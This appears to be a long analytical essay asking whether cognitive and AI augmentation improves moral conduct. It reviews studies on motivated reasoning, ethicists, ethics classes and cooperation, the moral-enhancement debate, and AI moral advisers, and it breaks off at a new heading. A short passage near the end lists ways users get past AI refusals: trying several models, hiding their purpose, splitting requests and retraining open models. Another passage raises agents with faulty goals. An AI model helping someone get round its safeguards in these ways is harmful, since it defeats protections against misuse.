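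Stagnaro and colleagues list one successful independent replication, six failures and three mixed results. One of the failures, *Reasons and the "Motivated Numeracy Effect"*, found politically biased reasoning in general but no sign that numerate people were more prone to it. Another, *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning*, found no significant difference between Democrats and Republicans among 1,114 people who read tables on topics such as masks, vaccines and lockdowns.

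The first claim is therefore too strong. People resist unwelcome evidence to some extent, but those who reason better usually interpret it more accurately, even on divisive topics. Most topics aren't divisive. Kahan and colleagues point out, for example, that Americans don't split along political lines over whether antibiotics cure bacterial infections.

Better reasoning may still leave political opponents as far apart as before. In the 2023 experiment, it made both sides more accurate by about the same amount, so the gap between them remained. These experiments also tested only whether people could read a table, and someone may read it correctly and still not change their mind about gun control.

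### Do ethicists behave better?

If moral reasoning improves conduct, professional ethicists should behave better than other professors. In *The Behavior of Ethicists*, Schwitzgebel and Rust (2014) reviewed their own studies of this question, which used 17 measures of conduct. They counted missing library books, watched who left rubbish behind at conferences, checked voting records and sent professors emails that seemed to come from students. They also asked about things they couldn't observe, such as how recently the professors had spoken to their mothers.

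Overall, ethicists behaved almost the same as other philosophers. Ethicists broke the relevant norm in 20.8% of observations and other philosophers in 21.1%. Ethicists answered slightly more of the emails (62% compared with 59%), but ethics books were more likely than other philosophy books to be missing from libraries.

The results for meat show how far opinion and conduct can diverge. Among the ethicists, 60% said that regularly eating the meat of mammals was morally bad, compared with 19% of professors outside philosophy. Yet 37% of the ethicists had eaten such meat at their last evening meal, compared with 45% of the non-philosophers, a difference that could be due to chance. Some ethicists do seem to act on their views, since 27% said they never ate mammals, about twice the share among non-philosophers.

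Most of the 17 measures concern small matters. Schwitzgebel and Rust acknowledge that they didn't test whether ethicists speak more gently to their children or better resist a false ideology. The comparison groups were also highly educated, so the results can't show whether education in general improves conduct. But the finding that ethicists behave no better than their peers no longer depends on one research team. Open Culture's *Do Ethicists Behave Better Than the Rest of Us?* (2019) describes other researchers' survey of 417 German-speaking professors, which Schwitzgebel has since cited as further evidence.

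### Can an ethics class change what people do?

Comparing ethicists with other professors doesn't show how studying ethics affected the ethicists, because they chose their field. Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020), in *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?*, came closer to measuring the effect of studying ethics with a controlled study of 1,332 students in four philosophy courses at a Californian university. About half of the students discussed the ethics of eating meat, and the rest discussed charitable giving.

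The meat groups read a short article arguing that enjoying the taste of meat doesn't justify the suffering of farm animals. They then discussed it for 50 minutes and could watch a video that included footage of factory farms. Afterwards, 43% of them agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29% of the charity groups.

The researchers also obtained 13,642 receipts from campus restaurants, so they didn't have to rely on what students said they ate. Before the discussions, 52% of larger purchases ($4.99 or more) in both groups contained meat. Afterwards, the figure fell to 45% in the meat groups and stayed at 52% in the charity groups. The result is more credible because the researchers had disagreed in advance. Peter Singer and Bradford Cokelet expected students to buy less meat, while Eric Schwitzgebel, who had led the research on ethicists, expected no detectable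 change.

Hardly any students became vegetarian. Many apparently just bought meat a little less often, and the effect showed no sign of fading over several weeks. In another experiment, students randomly assigned to learn about meat's role in climate change reduced their meat consumption by 5.6 percentage points, with no sign of reversal over three years.

It's unclear whether the arguments themselves changed what the Californian students bought. Their opinions about factory-farmed meat correlated only weakly with their later meat purchases (−0.13), accounting for less than 2% of the variation. All the teachers who led the meat discussions were vegetarians, so they may have made avoiding meat seem more normal. The footage may also have upset some students.

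The study had other weaknesses. It assigned many of the students to groups only roughly at random and had receipts for only 495 of them. In a separate test with restaurant vouchers, just 10% of students in each group chose a meatless meal, though few students used the vouchers. The charity groups had read that it is wrong to spend money on luxuries instead of saving lives. Yet they were less inclined than the meat groups to give up expensive luxuries, so a moral argument can fail and perhaps even backfire.

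*Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics*, by Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, found an effect again with 730 students. But *Meaningfully reducing meat consumption is an unsolved problem* reviews the most rigorous trials and concludes that no approach to reducing the consumption of animal products is well validated. Red and processed meat seem easier to reduce, but people may then eat more chicken and fish, which would probably be worse for animals. According to *Can we do useful meta-analysis?*, the review is useful but has important limitations.

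Schwitzgebel and colleagues suggest that people largely follow their peers, which could explain why a class might affect students even though years of study don't seem to affect ethicists. A discussion may change what students think their classmates find normal, while ethicists continue to live among colleagues who eat meat. Another possibility is that philosophy changes people when they are young, and that professors' habits are already fixed.

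Both explanations fit the evidence, so the second claim is also too strong. Teaching people about a moral issue can change what they do, but often only slightly, and their conduct can change much less than their opinions. Persuading people may therefore not be enough, though if even half of those who adopted a new belief acted on it, the effect across a billion people could still be large.

### Why intelligent groups cooperate more

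The best evidence against the objection comes from experiments with the prisoner's dilemma, a game about whether people cooperate when each of them could gain by cheating. In the version that Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2016), in *Intelligence, Personality and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, used, a player's points in each round were:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
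|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 48 | 12 |
| Player defects | 50 | 25 |

In a single round, defecting always earns more, whatever the partner does. But if both players defect, each gets 25 points instead of 48.

Repetition matters because the partner can respond. Suppose each round has a 75% chance of being followed by another, so that a match lasts four rounds on average. Suppose also that the partner cooperates until the player defects, and then defects for the rest of the match. A player who always defects scores 2 points more than one who always cooperates in the first round, but 23 fewer in every later round. The defector can therefore expect 50 + (3 × 25) = 125 points over the match, compared with 4 × 48 = 192 for the cooperator.

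More generally, if the chance of another round is p, cooperating with this partner is at least as good as defecting when

48 / (1 − p) ≥ 50 + 25p / (1 − p)

This simplifies to p ≥ 0.08, so even an 8% chance of meeting again is enough. But cooperation isn't guaranteed, because if everyone else always defects, a player who cooperates alone only loses points. A group can therefore get stuck at 25 points each.

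Proto and colleagues measured people's intelligence and split them into higher- and lower-scoring groups, who played only within their own group. According to *Rationality and Cooperation* (Moghaddasi Kelishomi, Sgroi and Sofianos, 2026), only the more intelligent groups settled into cooperation. Groups that scored high on agreeableness or conscientiousness also cooperated at different rates from low-scoring groups, but those differences wore off, while the effect of intelligence was large and persistent.

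One likely reason is that cooperation requires players to stick to a plan when breaking it would bring an immediate gain. Proto and colleagues compare failing to do this to "goal neglect", in which someone can repeat a rule but fails to apply it. In one test, people read out letters on the right of a screen and had to switch to the left when a minus sign appeared. Those with lower intelligence scores were more likely to ignore the sign, even if they could state the rule. Consistent with this explanation, intelligence had a strong effect in games where cheating brought a short-term gain and a long-term loss.

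A single mistake in a repeated prisoner's dilemma can lower both players' scores for many rounds. Suppose two players each copy the other's last move, and one of them defects by accident. The other retaliates in the next round, by which time the first has gone back to cooperating. They then alternate between 50 and 12 points, averaging 31 instead of 48, until one of them breaks the pattern.

Moghaddasi Kelishomi and colleagues tested whether intelligence was the only mental ability that helped people cooperate. They measured rationality by how consistently people made 25 choices about money and risk, and grouped them by the results. The most consistent groups cooperated more and earned more. Consistent people made fewer mistakes in carrying out their plans, while more intelligent people were better at adjusting to what their partners had done. The two abilities were only mildly correlated.

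These findings count strongly against the idea that ability is morally neutral. People deal repeatedly with colleagues, neighbours, customers and suppliers, and governments with one another. Many broken agreements may come from short-sightedness or carelessness rather than malice. If so, people who think further ahead would treat each other better even if they were no kinder.

The benefits can also spread to less intelligent people. Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2022) found in *Intelligence, Errors, and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* that mixed groups cooperated more and earned more overall than groups separated by intelligence. Less intelligent players did better in mixed groups, though more intelligent players did worse.

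There is also some evidence that more intelligent people behave well in games played only once. Proto and colleagues cite a trust game in which one player could send money to another, who could then send some back. More intelligent people sent more as first players. As second players, they returned more to partners who had sent a lot and less to those who had sent little. Returning money in a single game brings no future reward, so long-term self-interest can't explain it.

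### Cooperation with whom?

Intelligent people don't always use their intelligence to cooperate. In *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues found that telling players how intelligent their partners were reduced cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. More intelligent players were less trusting when their partners were less able. In another game, where players had to coordinate but preferred different outcomes, more intelligent players tried to force the outcome they liked best.

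Cooperation can also harm people outside the group, although it did not in the laboratory game. Two firms that secretly agree to keep prices high are also in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each could gain customers by cutting its prices, but would then lose the profits from future cooperation. Managers who were more patient and made fewer mistakes would be better at maintaining the agreement, and their customers would pay more.

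Repeated dealings also protect only those who can reward or punish the other party. A factory owner has a reason to treat a regular supplier fairly, but may have no such reason to protect people who will suffer from the factory's pollution in fifty years. Farm animals can't retaliate either. Greater intelligence might help someone see that these harms are wrong, but the evidence about ethicists gives little reason to expect that this would be enough to stop people from causing them.

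Proto and colleagues assume that players at all levels of intelligence want much the same thing, an efficient outcome with fairly equal payoffs. If so, intelligence helps people achieve a decent aim they already have, but their work doesn't show that it would give such an aim to people who lack one.

### Printing, the internet and the midterms

Past information technologies have made both good and bad aims easier to pursue. The printing press helped to spread the work of Copernicus and the anatomist Andreas Vesalius, whose most important books both appeared in 1543. It also helped to spread the *Malleus Maleficarum*, a witch-hunting manual first published in the 1480s. Printers reissued it many times over the next two centuries, during which European courts executed tens of thousands of people for witchcraft.

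Printing also spread the case against the trials. Reginald Scot attacked belief in witchcraft in 1584, and the Jesuit Friedrich Spee condemned the use of torture to extract confessions in 1631. Better information may eventually have helped to end the persecution, but too late for most of its victims. We can't tell whether printing caused more or fewer executions overall, because we can't compare this history with one without printing. But the same technology can spread a major scientific advance and a deadly error at the same time.

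In 2022, Philipp Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues reviewed nearly 500 articles about digital media and democracy. They found that digital media tended to go with more political participation and consumption of political information, but also with less trust in politics and more polarisation. The benefits appeared more often in autocracies and new democracies, and the harms were more pronounced in established democracies. Much of the evidence was correlational, so some of these differences may have other causes, but they suggest that the effects of more information depend partly on the society.

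AI had similarly mixed uses in the US midterm elections of November 2026. In an AP-NORC poll published that October, 21% of adults said they had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or ballot issue. NPR reported on a test of seven chatbots in which 14% of the October answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated.

Campaigns also used AI to make advertisements. Some uses were fairly harmless, such as replacing stock footage, but one video showed a Texas Senate candidate delivering a fabricated monologue. By 11 October, according to Fortune, the Wesleyan Media Project had found 220 campaign videos made at least partly with AI, and more than 70% didn't disclose it. These figures don't measure whether voters ended up better or worse informed overall.

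The people who made the fake monologue presumably knew the candidate had never given it, so more accurate information would not have corrected them. Better AI would probably have helped them make a more convincing video, and helped an honest voter check whether the video was real.

The third claim therefore holds up best, though greater ability isn't equally useful for every aim. It helps people keep agreements that benefit everyone involved, and such agreements make up a large part of ordinary life. It does much less to protect people outside those agreements, or people whom others can deceive without getting caught.

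## Does augmentation do more harm than good where moral motivation is weak?

For most people with weak moral motives, greater abilities would probably do more good than harm. But a few people might use their abilities in ways that kill a great many others, on purpose or by mistake. So the overall effect depends on how many people gain the power to kill on that scale, how likely each of them is to use it, and how often others can stop them.

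Philosophers have debated this since 2008, mostly with drugs and genetic changes in mind, which differ from AI in important ways. The debate rests on an older disagreement about whether judging an act to be right is enough to make someone do it.

### Does judging an act right make people do it?

Suppose a factory manager studies the evidence with an AI's help. She concludes that her factory is poisoning a river and that she ought to stop it, though this would cost her a bonus.

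Socrates would expect the manager to stop polluting. In Plato's *Protagoras*, he claims that nobody who believes another course of action is better will continue with the present one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* (2008) explains how the philosopher R. M. Hare reached a similar conclusion in the 1950s. Hare thought that moral judgements serve to guide conduct, so judging "I ought to do this" involves giving oneself a command, and anyone who sincerely accepts that command obeys it if they can. On his view, if the manager says she ought to stop but carries on, either she can't help it or she means only that other people would say she ought to stop.

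This doesn't seem true of everyone. J. L. Austin gave the example of a diner who takes two portions of ice cream at a college dinner where there is one for each person. The diner might be going against his principles, but he doesn't snatch the food or lose control of himself. Philosophers call it weakness of will when people freely act against their own better judgement. Donald Davidson was certain that this happens. On his account, the manager can judge stopping to be better "all things considered" without concluding unconditionally that it is better, and people act on the unconditional conclusion.

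Most philosophers now hold weaker views than Socrates did. Internalists think that anyone who sincerely judges an act to be right must have at least some motive to do it, though other desires may be stronger. Externalists think that the motive depends on something else, such as a desire to do the right thing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006) gives the argument for internalism that motives reliably change when judgements do. If someone who protests outside an abortion clinic becomes convinced that abortion is permissible, we expect her to stop protesting. Externalists can explain this by saying that she wanted to do the right thing all along. They also point to the "amoralist", who seems to make moral judgements without caring about them. Internalists reply that the amoralist is insincere or doesn't understand moral words.

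A related theory, named after David Hume, holds that a belief cannot motivate anyone without a desire. The theory fits externalism well, but some of Hume's followers are internalists. They think a moral judgement expresses a desire, so anyone who makes one already has a motive.

### What each view predicts

If Socrates was right, an AI that helped people see what is right would also make them do it. If internalism is true, it would give them a motive to do it, but perhaps not a strong enough one. The manager might give up a bonus of £1,000 but not one of £100,000. If externalism is true, the AI would improve the behaviour only of people who already wanted to do right. A manager who cared only about her bonus could ask it how to hide the pollution.

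All of these predictions are about AI that improves moral judgement. An AI that only taught people chemistry might not change their conduct even if Socrates was right.

The choice between internalism and externalism matters less here than it might seem, because both allow for weakness of will. Both are also compatible with the finding that many ethicists eat meat they think it is wrong to eat.

In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), Bostrom sets out the "orthogonality thesis", which holds that a mind with almost any level of intelligence could have almost any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at predicting, planning and finding means to an end, so a mind could be highly intelligent without forming any moral beliefs. The thesis is only about what is possible, so it is compatible with intelligence and decent conduct tending to go together in people, as they did in the prisoner's dilemma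 experiments. But if the thesis is true, making a person or an AI more intelligent doesn't guarantee better goals.

### Persson and Savulescu's argument

In 2008 the philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argued that making people more intelligent could be disastrous if their morals didn't improve too. They developed the argument in a 2012 book, *Unfit for the Future*. Their critic John Harris quotes its five claims in full in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* (Harris, 2010). In short:

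1. It is much easier to cause great harm than to do an equal amount of good.
2. Scientific progress, which cognitive enhancement would speed up, lets ever smaller groups, and even individuals, harm millions of people.
3. In a population as large as ours, some people will want to do this unless humanity becomes much more moral.
4. Nobody can yet produce such a large moral improvement, or is likely to soon.
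5. So scientific progress is in one respect for the worse, and cognitive enhancement makes it more so, until effective moral enhancement arrives.

They concluded that moral enhancement is urgent. *Moral Enhancement* (Douglas, 2008) defines it as giving oneself morally better motives. *The Duty to be Morally Enhanced* (Persson and Savulescu, 2017) adds that becoming more able to do good doesn't count as moral enhancement. Someone who learns to swim better, for example, may find it easier to save drowning people but is no more willing to try.

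They want to strengthen altruism and a sense of justice. They think evolution adapted both to life in small groups with simple tools, so people care most about those near them and about the near future. Our sympathy also doesn't grow in proportion to the number of victims.

Persson and Savulescu doubt that education can correct this fast enough, so they want research into drugs and genetic methods as well. The early evidence isn't encouraging, because the hormone oxytocin can increase trust and generosity, but perhaps only towards one's own group. In some experiments, people who had taken it were more willing to sacrifice one person to save several others if that person was of a different race. Persson and Savulescu call their proposal cautious, and accept that safe and effective methods may never arrive.

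### Is it easier to harm than to help?

Harris calls the first claim "totally implausible". In 2009 a passenger, Jasper Schuringa, overpowered a man who was trying to blow up an aircraft with 290 people on board, and probably saved them all within minutes. Smallpox killed at least 300 million people in the twentieth century, and vaccination eradicated it, which protects everyone born since.

In *Getting Moral Enhancement Right*, Persson and Savulescu (2011) reply that such opportunities are rare. Most drivers could kill several people on any day by steering into a crowd, but few ever get the chance to save as many. To save lives, someone has to be in the right place when a threat arises and be able to stop it. The eradication campaign also took ten years and had to reach every country, whereas someone who released a more lethal strain could kill as many people much faster.

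They also compare a life to a house of cards, which stands only if nearly all the cards stay in place, so removing one is enough to bring it down. This explains well why random interference with a body or a power grid usually does damage.

Persson and Savulescu also give a weaker argument. They say that killing someone does more harm than saving the same person does good, because the killer takes away the victim's whole future, while the rescuer provides only one of the many things that future depends on. But they define a benefit as making someone better off than that person would have been without the action. If a drowning man would otherwise have died and goes on to live forty good years, his rescuer has given him forty years, as much as a killer would have taken.

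Causing harm does seem easier in general, but the argument for urgency depends on particular weapons and defences. A good vaccine that everyone has already received could make one kind of attack nearly useless, though there might be no time to develop a vaccine against a new disease.

### One in a million, a million times

Suppose n people are able to cause a catastrophe, and each has a probability p of doing so in a given year. The chance that at least one of them does it is

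1 − (1 − p)^n

The term (1 − p)^n is the chance that all n people refrain. Here are some results:

| People with the ability | p = 1 in a million | p = 1 in 10 million |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | 1% |
| 1 million | 63% | 9.5% |
| 10 million | over 99.9% | 63% |

These probabilities are invented, because nobody knows the value of p. But Persson and Savulescu suggest that "perhaps millions" of people will gain the power to destroy life on Earth this century. In that case, the risk would be enormous even if almost everyone were decent.

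Better morals would help a great deal. If a million people have the ability, cutting p tenfold reduces the yearly risk from 63% to about 10%. But the risk over ten years would still be 63%, and a tenfold rise in the number of capable people would cancel the improvement. To keep the yearly risk at 0.1% with a million capable people, p would have to be one in a billion.

The calculation assumes that people decide independently, but some may belong to the same sect or army. Suppose the million people formed 1,000 groups of 1,000, and everyone in a group always acted together. If p were still one in a million for each person, the yearly chance of any attack would be only 0.1%, but an attack would involve 1,000 people at once.

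The model also assumes that nobody stops an attack. If defences stopped 90% of attacks at random, the risk would fall as much as if p were cut tenfold. So in this model, better defences can substitute for better morals, and humanity doesn't necessarily need moral enhancement to survive.

### Accidents and good intentions

People can also cause disasters by accident. Harris cites the astronomer Martin Rees, who warned that a global village will have its global village idiots. Persson and Savulescu agree that incompetence and negligence are dangerous, but say they focused on malice because they were arguing for moral enhancement.

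The omission affects how much moral enhancement could achieve. Suppose a million people each have a one in a million chance per year of causing a catastrophe, half of it from malice and half from carelessness. If moral enhancement cut the risk from malice tenfold but left carelessness unchanged, the yearly risk of a catastrophe would fall from 63% to 42%, rather than to the 10% we would get if all the risk came from malice. More intelligent people might well be less careless, so cognitive enhancement could reduce the risk from carelessness. Kinder people might also take more care, in which case moral enhancement would bring the risk below 42%.

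Even careful people with good motives can cause harm when any one of them can act alone. Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this the unilateralist's curse. Suppose ten laboratories have each made the same discovery about a virus. Publishing it would do more harm than good, but each laboratory judges this for itself and has a 16% chance of wrongly concluding that publishing would do good. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.84^10, or about 82%.

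Stronger altruism wouldn't solve this, because a scientist who wrongly believed that publication would save lives might be even more determined to publish. Better judgement would help. If each laboratory had only a 2% chance of making the mistake, the chance of publication would fall to about 18%.

AI could reduce the problem even if it were no more accurate than the scientists. If all ten laboratories followed the same AI, and it had a 16% chance of being wrong, the chance of publication would be 16% instead of 82%. Shared errors make a crowd's average worse, but they help here because the laboratories would have one chance to be wrong instead of ten. But they would also be less likely to publish a beneficial discovery that looked dangerous.

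### Harris: reasoning and freedom

Harris thinks reasoning and education are our best means of moral improvement. Racial prejudice, for example, usually includes false beliefs, which evidence can correct. He credits education, knowledge, public disapproval and laws with a dramatic fall in racism over the past century. If he is right, cognitive enhancement would be a large part of moral enhancement.

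Persson and Savulescu accept that knowledge helps against racism, but they point to the violence in Rwanda and the former Yugoslavia in the 1990s as evidence that hostility to outsiders can return quickly. They also say that reasoning can't cure weakness of will, because weak-willed people already know what they ought to do. Harris himself writes that people are "lamentably bad" at doing what they know they should. His examples also give their reply some support, since laws and public disapproval work partly by penalising racist behaviour.

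In a later book, Harris wrote that weakness of will calls for something like "stiffening the sinews" rather than moral enhancement. Persson and Savulescu (2016), in *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason*, answer that this must mean strengthening people's motivation, which is what they propose. This seems right, although people can also work around weakness of will by planning ahead. Someone who can't resist gambling may still ask a casino to ban them, and an AI could help people make such plans.

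Harris's other main objection is about freedom. Quoting Milton, he says that people must be "free to fall", because there is no virtue in doing what one must. Persson and Savulescu reply that if freedom is compatible with our choices having causes, someone whose good motives cause good choices is as free as any naturally virtuous person. If freedom instead requires choices that nothing fully determines, then no drug could fully determine our choices while we remained free. They add that women are on average more altruistic than men, and nobody thinks women are less free.

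This is a good answer about free will, but people can also take away each other's freedom. In 2008 Persson and Savulescu wrote that safe and effective moral enhancement should be compulsory, and they still don't rule out imposing it on people who haven't consented, especially children. A state that could impose moral enhancement might instead make its citizens obedient. Persson and Savulescu admit that imperfect people would have to run any such programme and could misuse it.

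Persson and Savulescu went further in a thought experiment about a "God Machine". This computer would monitor everyone's thoughts and change a person's mind just before they decided to commit murder, torture or rape. Harris finds the idea horrific, partly because nobody could challenge the machine. Persson and Savulescu think the freedom to commit such crimes is worth very little compared with the harm to the victims. They imagine an elected assembly that would review the machine's rules, though it couldn't remove the ban on killing innocent people. They don't expect anyone to build the machine in the foreseeable future.

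### Is progress also the way out?

Fenton (2010) argues in *The perils of failing to enhance* that Persson and Savulescu leave humanity "damned if you do, damned if you don't". Scientific progress gives malicious people better weapons, but developing drugs or genetic treatments that make people more moral would require a great deal of scientific progress.

Fenton also thinks they undervalue the benefits. They compared scientific progress to a lottery that it would be "almost crazy" to enter, with a 1% chance of losing everything and a 2% chance of a small gain. The comparison assumes that life is already so good that science can improve it only slightly. But many people live with disease, disability or failed harvests, and could gain far more. Progress may also be necessary for survival, for instance to stop climate change. Harris adds that people die every day from diseases that faster research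 might have cured.

Persson and Savulescu reply that they never proposed to halt cognitive enhancement, since it may help researchers find a way to improve people's morals. They had said only that progress is for the worse "in one respect". But their critics' reading is understandable because, according to Fenton, the 2008 paper also said that it "will be bad for us" if scientific knowledge keeps growing, and worse if enhancement speeds this up. In their reply to Fenton, *The turn for ultimate harm* (Persson and Savulescu, 2011), they suggested that technological development became bad on the whole around the middle of the last century, when people gained the means to destroy the world, and will stay bad until we can handle those means responsibly.

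Gordon and Ragonese (2022), in *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, still see a conflict in this position. If cognitive enhancement is too dangerous until moral enhancement is ready, waiting will delay moral enhancement too. They propose giving cognitive enhancement first to researchers trying to develop moral enhancement. Once they succeeded, other people could have cognitive enhancement if they accepted moral enhancement first.

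The proposal makes sense for a drug that regulators could keep off the market. It still relies on those first researchers being trustworthy, but a few hundred people are easier to supervise than the whole population. The proposal comes too late for AI, which more than a billion people already use.

### Can anyone enhance one without the other?

Carter and Gordon, in *On Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, argue that Persson and Savulescu draw too sharp a line between the two kinds of enhancement. They imagine a man called Derek who memorises sports statistics until he can barely hold a conversation or make everyday decisions. He knows more facts than most people, but his mind isn't flourishing, because he lacks wisdom. Wisdom includes knowing how to live well, and most philosophers who write about it think nobody can be both wise and wicked. If they are right, cognitive enhancement that made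 people wiser would also make them morally better.

Moral emotions also depend partly on cognitive abilities. Many philosophers think that emotions contain judgements. Being angry with someone, for example, involves believing that they did something wrong. To be angry only when anger is deserved, people must judge well who deserves it. Pavarini, McKeown and Singh (2018) add in *Smarter Than Thou, Holier Than Thou* that an apparently neutral ability such as attention can improve moral behaviour.

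Persson and Savulescu can accept most of this. They agree that moral reasoning has to guide stronger sympathy, for example by showing that it should extend to people of other races. But they worry about knowledge without wisdom, which clearly exists. An AI can teach someone how to make a poison without making them wise, and the harm to their victims is the same whether or not philosophers call this "cognitive enhancement".

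The most useful part of Carter and Gordon's paper is its practical advice to ask what a given enhancement would do, including whether it would lead people to treat each other better and whether it would make destructive technology easier to create or use. This approach works well for AI, which can both tutor children and help criminals.

### Ordinary selfishness

Besides the danger from a small number of people, Persson and Savulescu worry about problems that almost everyone contributes to, such as climate change. Hardly anyone wants to damage the climate, but people feel little responsibility for it because each person's share of the harm is tiny and most victims are far away or not yet born. Persson and Savulescu doubt that better technology will be enough, since people tend to spend what they save through efficiency on consuming more.

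But technology can also reduce the need for good motives. Suppose clean heating costs a household £500 a year more than gas, so only people who care quite a lot about the climate choose it. If better engineering makes it £50 a year cheaper than gas, people who don't care at all have a reason to switch. Augmentation can do a lot of good in such cases without improving anyone's character, which supports Fenton's side of the argument.

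No invention can give every harmful act an equally profitable harmless alternative. A fraudster, for example, profits from the victim's loss, so honesty will not always be as profitable. The manager's decision about the river could go either way, because AI might help her find a cheaper way to treat the waste or a better way to hide it.

### From drugs and genes to AI

Most of this debate took place before the release of ChatGPT in 2022. Three differences affect how well its arguments apply to AI.

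The first is speed. A new drug has to pass years of trials, and genetic changes to embryos would take decades to produce enhanced adults. A developer can give a new model to hundreds of millions of people in a day. This makes it harder to wait for moral enhancement, or to notice a problem before it spreads. But causing a catastrophe may take materials, equipment and practical skill as well as access to AI. The n in the formula is the number of people who have everything they need to cause one, and nobody knows how much AI has raised it.

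AI can also refuse requests. A drug that improved a chemist's memory would work whether she was developing a medicine or a poison, but a chatbot can help with the medicine and refuse to help with the poison, so it can raise people's abilities selectively. Refusing is much less intrusive than the God Machine, because the chemist remains free to think what she likes and to look for help elsewhere.

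The main weakness of refusals is also that users can look elsewhere. If ten models each independently refused a dangerous request 90% of the time, someone who tried all ten would get help from at least one 65% of the time. Users can also hide their purpose or split a request into harmless-looking parts. If anyone can download a model, people can retrain it to stop refusing.

Finally, AI can help with defence by speeding up vaccine design and finding software flaws before criminals do, as it has with the Linux operating system. Drugs that improved researchers' thinking would also help, but more slowly. Suppose AI increased the number of people able to cause a catastrophe from 1,000 to 100,000, each with a one in a million chance of trying in a given year. The yearly risk of a catastrophe would rise from 0.1% to 9.5%. Refusals and defences together would have to stop 99% of the attempts to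 bring it back to 0.1%.

Defence may be possible against some threats and not others. A software update protects everyone who installs it from the flaw it fixes, but an attacker needs only one computer that nobody has updated. Defence against a new disease takes longer, because factories have to make the vaccine and people have to take it.

AI also poses a risk that drugs don't, because an AI agent can pursue a goal, and by the orthogonality thesis that goal could be a bad one. If one copy of an agent had a fault that made it dangerous, the other copies would probably have it too, so the risks from a million copies wouldn't be independent. Improving people's morals would do nothing about such a fault, except perhaps by making developers more careful.

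The known misuse of AI in 2026 doesn't settle how large these risks are. People used it for fraud, hacking and faked videos, including one of a candidate in the US midterms. This confirms that some people with bad aims will use AI when they can, but it is poor evidence about p, because most people who would fake a video would never try to kill a million people. A year without a catastrophe wouldn't be very reassuring either, because even if the yearly risk were 10%, we would expect nine such years out of ten.

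## Can AI or institutions make up for weak moral motivation?

No drug or genetic treatment yet makes people reliably kinder or fairer. AI might still improve their conduct, for instance by helping them live up to values they already have. Institutions such as courts and markets can also get decent behaviour from people with ordinary motives. Both approaches can achieve a lot, but neither works unless at least some people want to do right.

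### An adviser that applies the user's values

People sometimes act badly only because they lack time or information. *The Artificial Moral Advisor. The “Ideal Observer” Meets Artificial Intelligence* (Giubilini and Savulescu, 2017) gives the example of someone who wants to recycle an empty cup but doesn't know what it is made of or where the rubbish in each bin ends up. The paper proposes software to help in such cases. Users would tell the software what they care about, or answer questions so it could work out their principles. It would then gather the relevant facts and rank the options by how well they fit those principles. For instance, it could tell someone who cares about animals which eggs to buy.

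The idea comes from the philosopher Roderick Firth, who tried to explain what moral statements mean by imagining an "ideal observer". This observer knows all the non-moral facts, can picture them all at once, and is impartial, unemotional and consistent. The artificial adviser would have some of these qualities, but its conclusions would take the form "if these are your principles, you ought to do this".

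An adviser that applies anyone's values could also apply a bad person's. Giubilini and Savulescu would therefore have experts build in limits, so that it never advised anyone to kill or steal. Killing is occasionally justified, for example to save others, but they think such cases are rare enough that the adviser would be useful without covering them. These limits might prevent some crimes, but they wouldn't make anyone more generous. A factory manager who cared only about her bonus would get good advice on how to earn it within the limits.

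The adviser might also lead people to reconsider their principles. Giubilini and Savulescu imagine an adviser telling a utilitarian, who believes in doing as much good as possible, to give half his income to charity. He might settle on a third, which could still be far more than he gave before. But he might instead decide that utilitarianism demands too much and look for a more comfortable theory.

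### An adviser that only asks questions

Lara and Deckers (2019) object in *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement* that this adviser would leave its users too passive. Once they had chosen their values, they would only have to accept or reject its recommendations, without understanding the reasons for them. If the machine stopped working, they might be no better at moral decisions than before. They would also have little reason to question the values they had chosen.

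Lara and Deckers would prefer an assistant that works more like Socrates, who questioned people's opinions instead of telling them what to think. The user would always give the first answer and make the final decision. In between, the assistant would:

- check the user's claims against the evidence;
- point out unclear words and invalid arguments;
- describe what moral theories and common opinion have to say;
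- warn the user about tiredness, hunger or anything else that might impair their judgement;
- suggest how to carry out the decision.

Suppose the manager says her factory's waste is harmless because it is within the legal limit. The assistant might ask what she means by "harmless", show her how many fish have died downstream, and ask whether she would accept the same argument from a factory upstream of her house.

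Lara and Deckers want an assistant that isn't biased towards any particular values, but this one would still press people to be consistent. In arguing against letting machines make moral decisions, they point out that logic alone can't show that consistency is good. People can also be consistent without being decent. If the manager replied that everyone should look after themselves, and that she would expect no better from a factory upstream, her position would be consistent but no kinder to the people who live by the river.

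### From advice to action

The main objection to both advisers is that they improve people's judgement but not their motives, so they may not help someone with a weak will. Lara and Deckers accept that, at first, AI can correct only the limits of people's thinking. Giubilini and Savulescu accept that moral judgements lead to action only with the help of emotions, and cite patients with brain damage who know how they should behave but don't behave that way.

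One reply is that good arguments can change what people care about. Lara and Deckers add that virtual reality could make the suffering of distant people more vivid, and that people may commit more to decisions they reach themselves. This is plausible, but professional ethicists hear many good arguments and don't seem to behave better than their colleagues.

Reminders may be more useful, because people often know what is right but forget it when they need to act on it. Giubilini and Savulescu suggest that sensors could detect when someone's physical state is likely to affect their conduct. They cite a study in which married people with low blood sugar were more aggressive towards their spouses. An AI that detected low blood sugar could suggest postponing a difficult conversation until after dinner.

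People can also make a commitment while their intentions are good. The manager could have an AI send the river's pollution readings to the regulator every week. She would then have to act to hide the pollution, whereas before she could hide it by doing nothing.

Finally, people might improve with practice. Lara and Deckers care more about teaching people to reason about moral questions than about giving them the right answers. Someone who regularly had to defend their decisions might get into the habit of considering other people, although neither paper tested this.

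All of these methods require the user to want help, at least for long enough to turn it on. They suit people who mean well but fail to act well, and offer much less to people who don't care about acting morally, because those people have no reason to use a moral adviser.

### Can AI make people give more?

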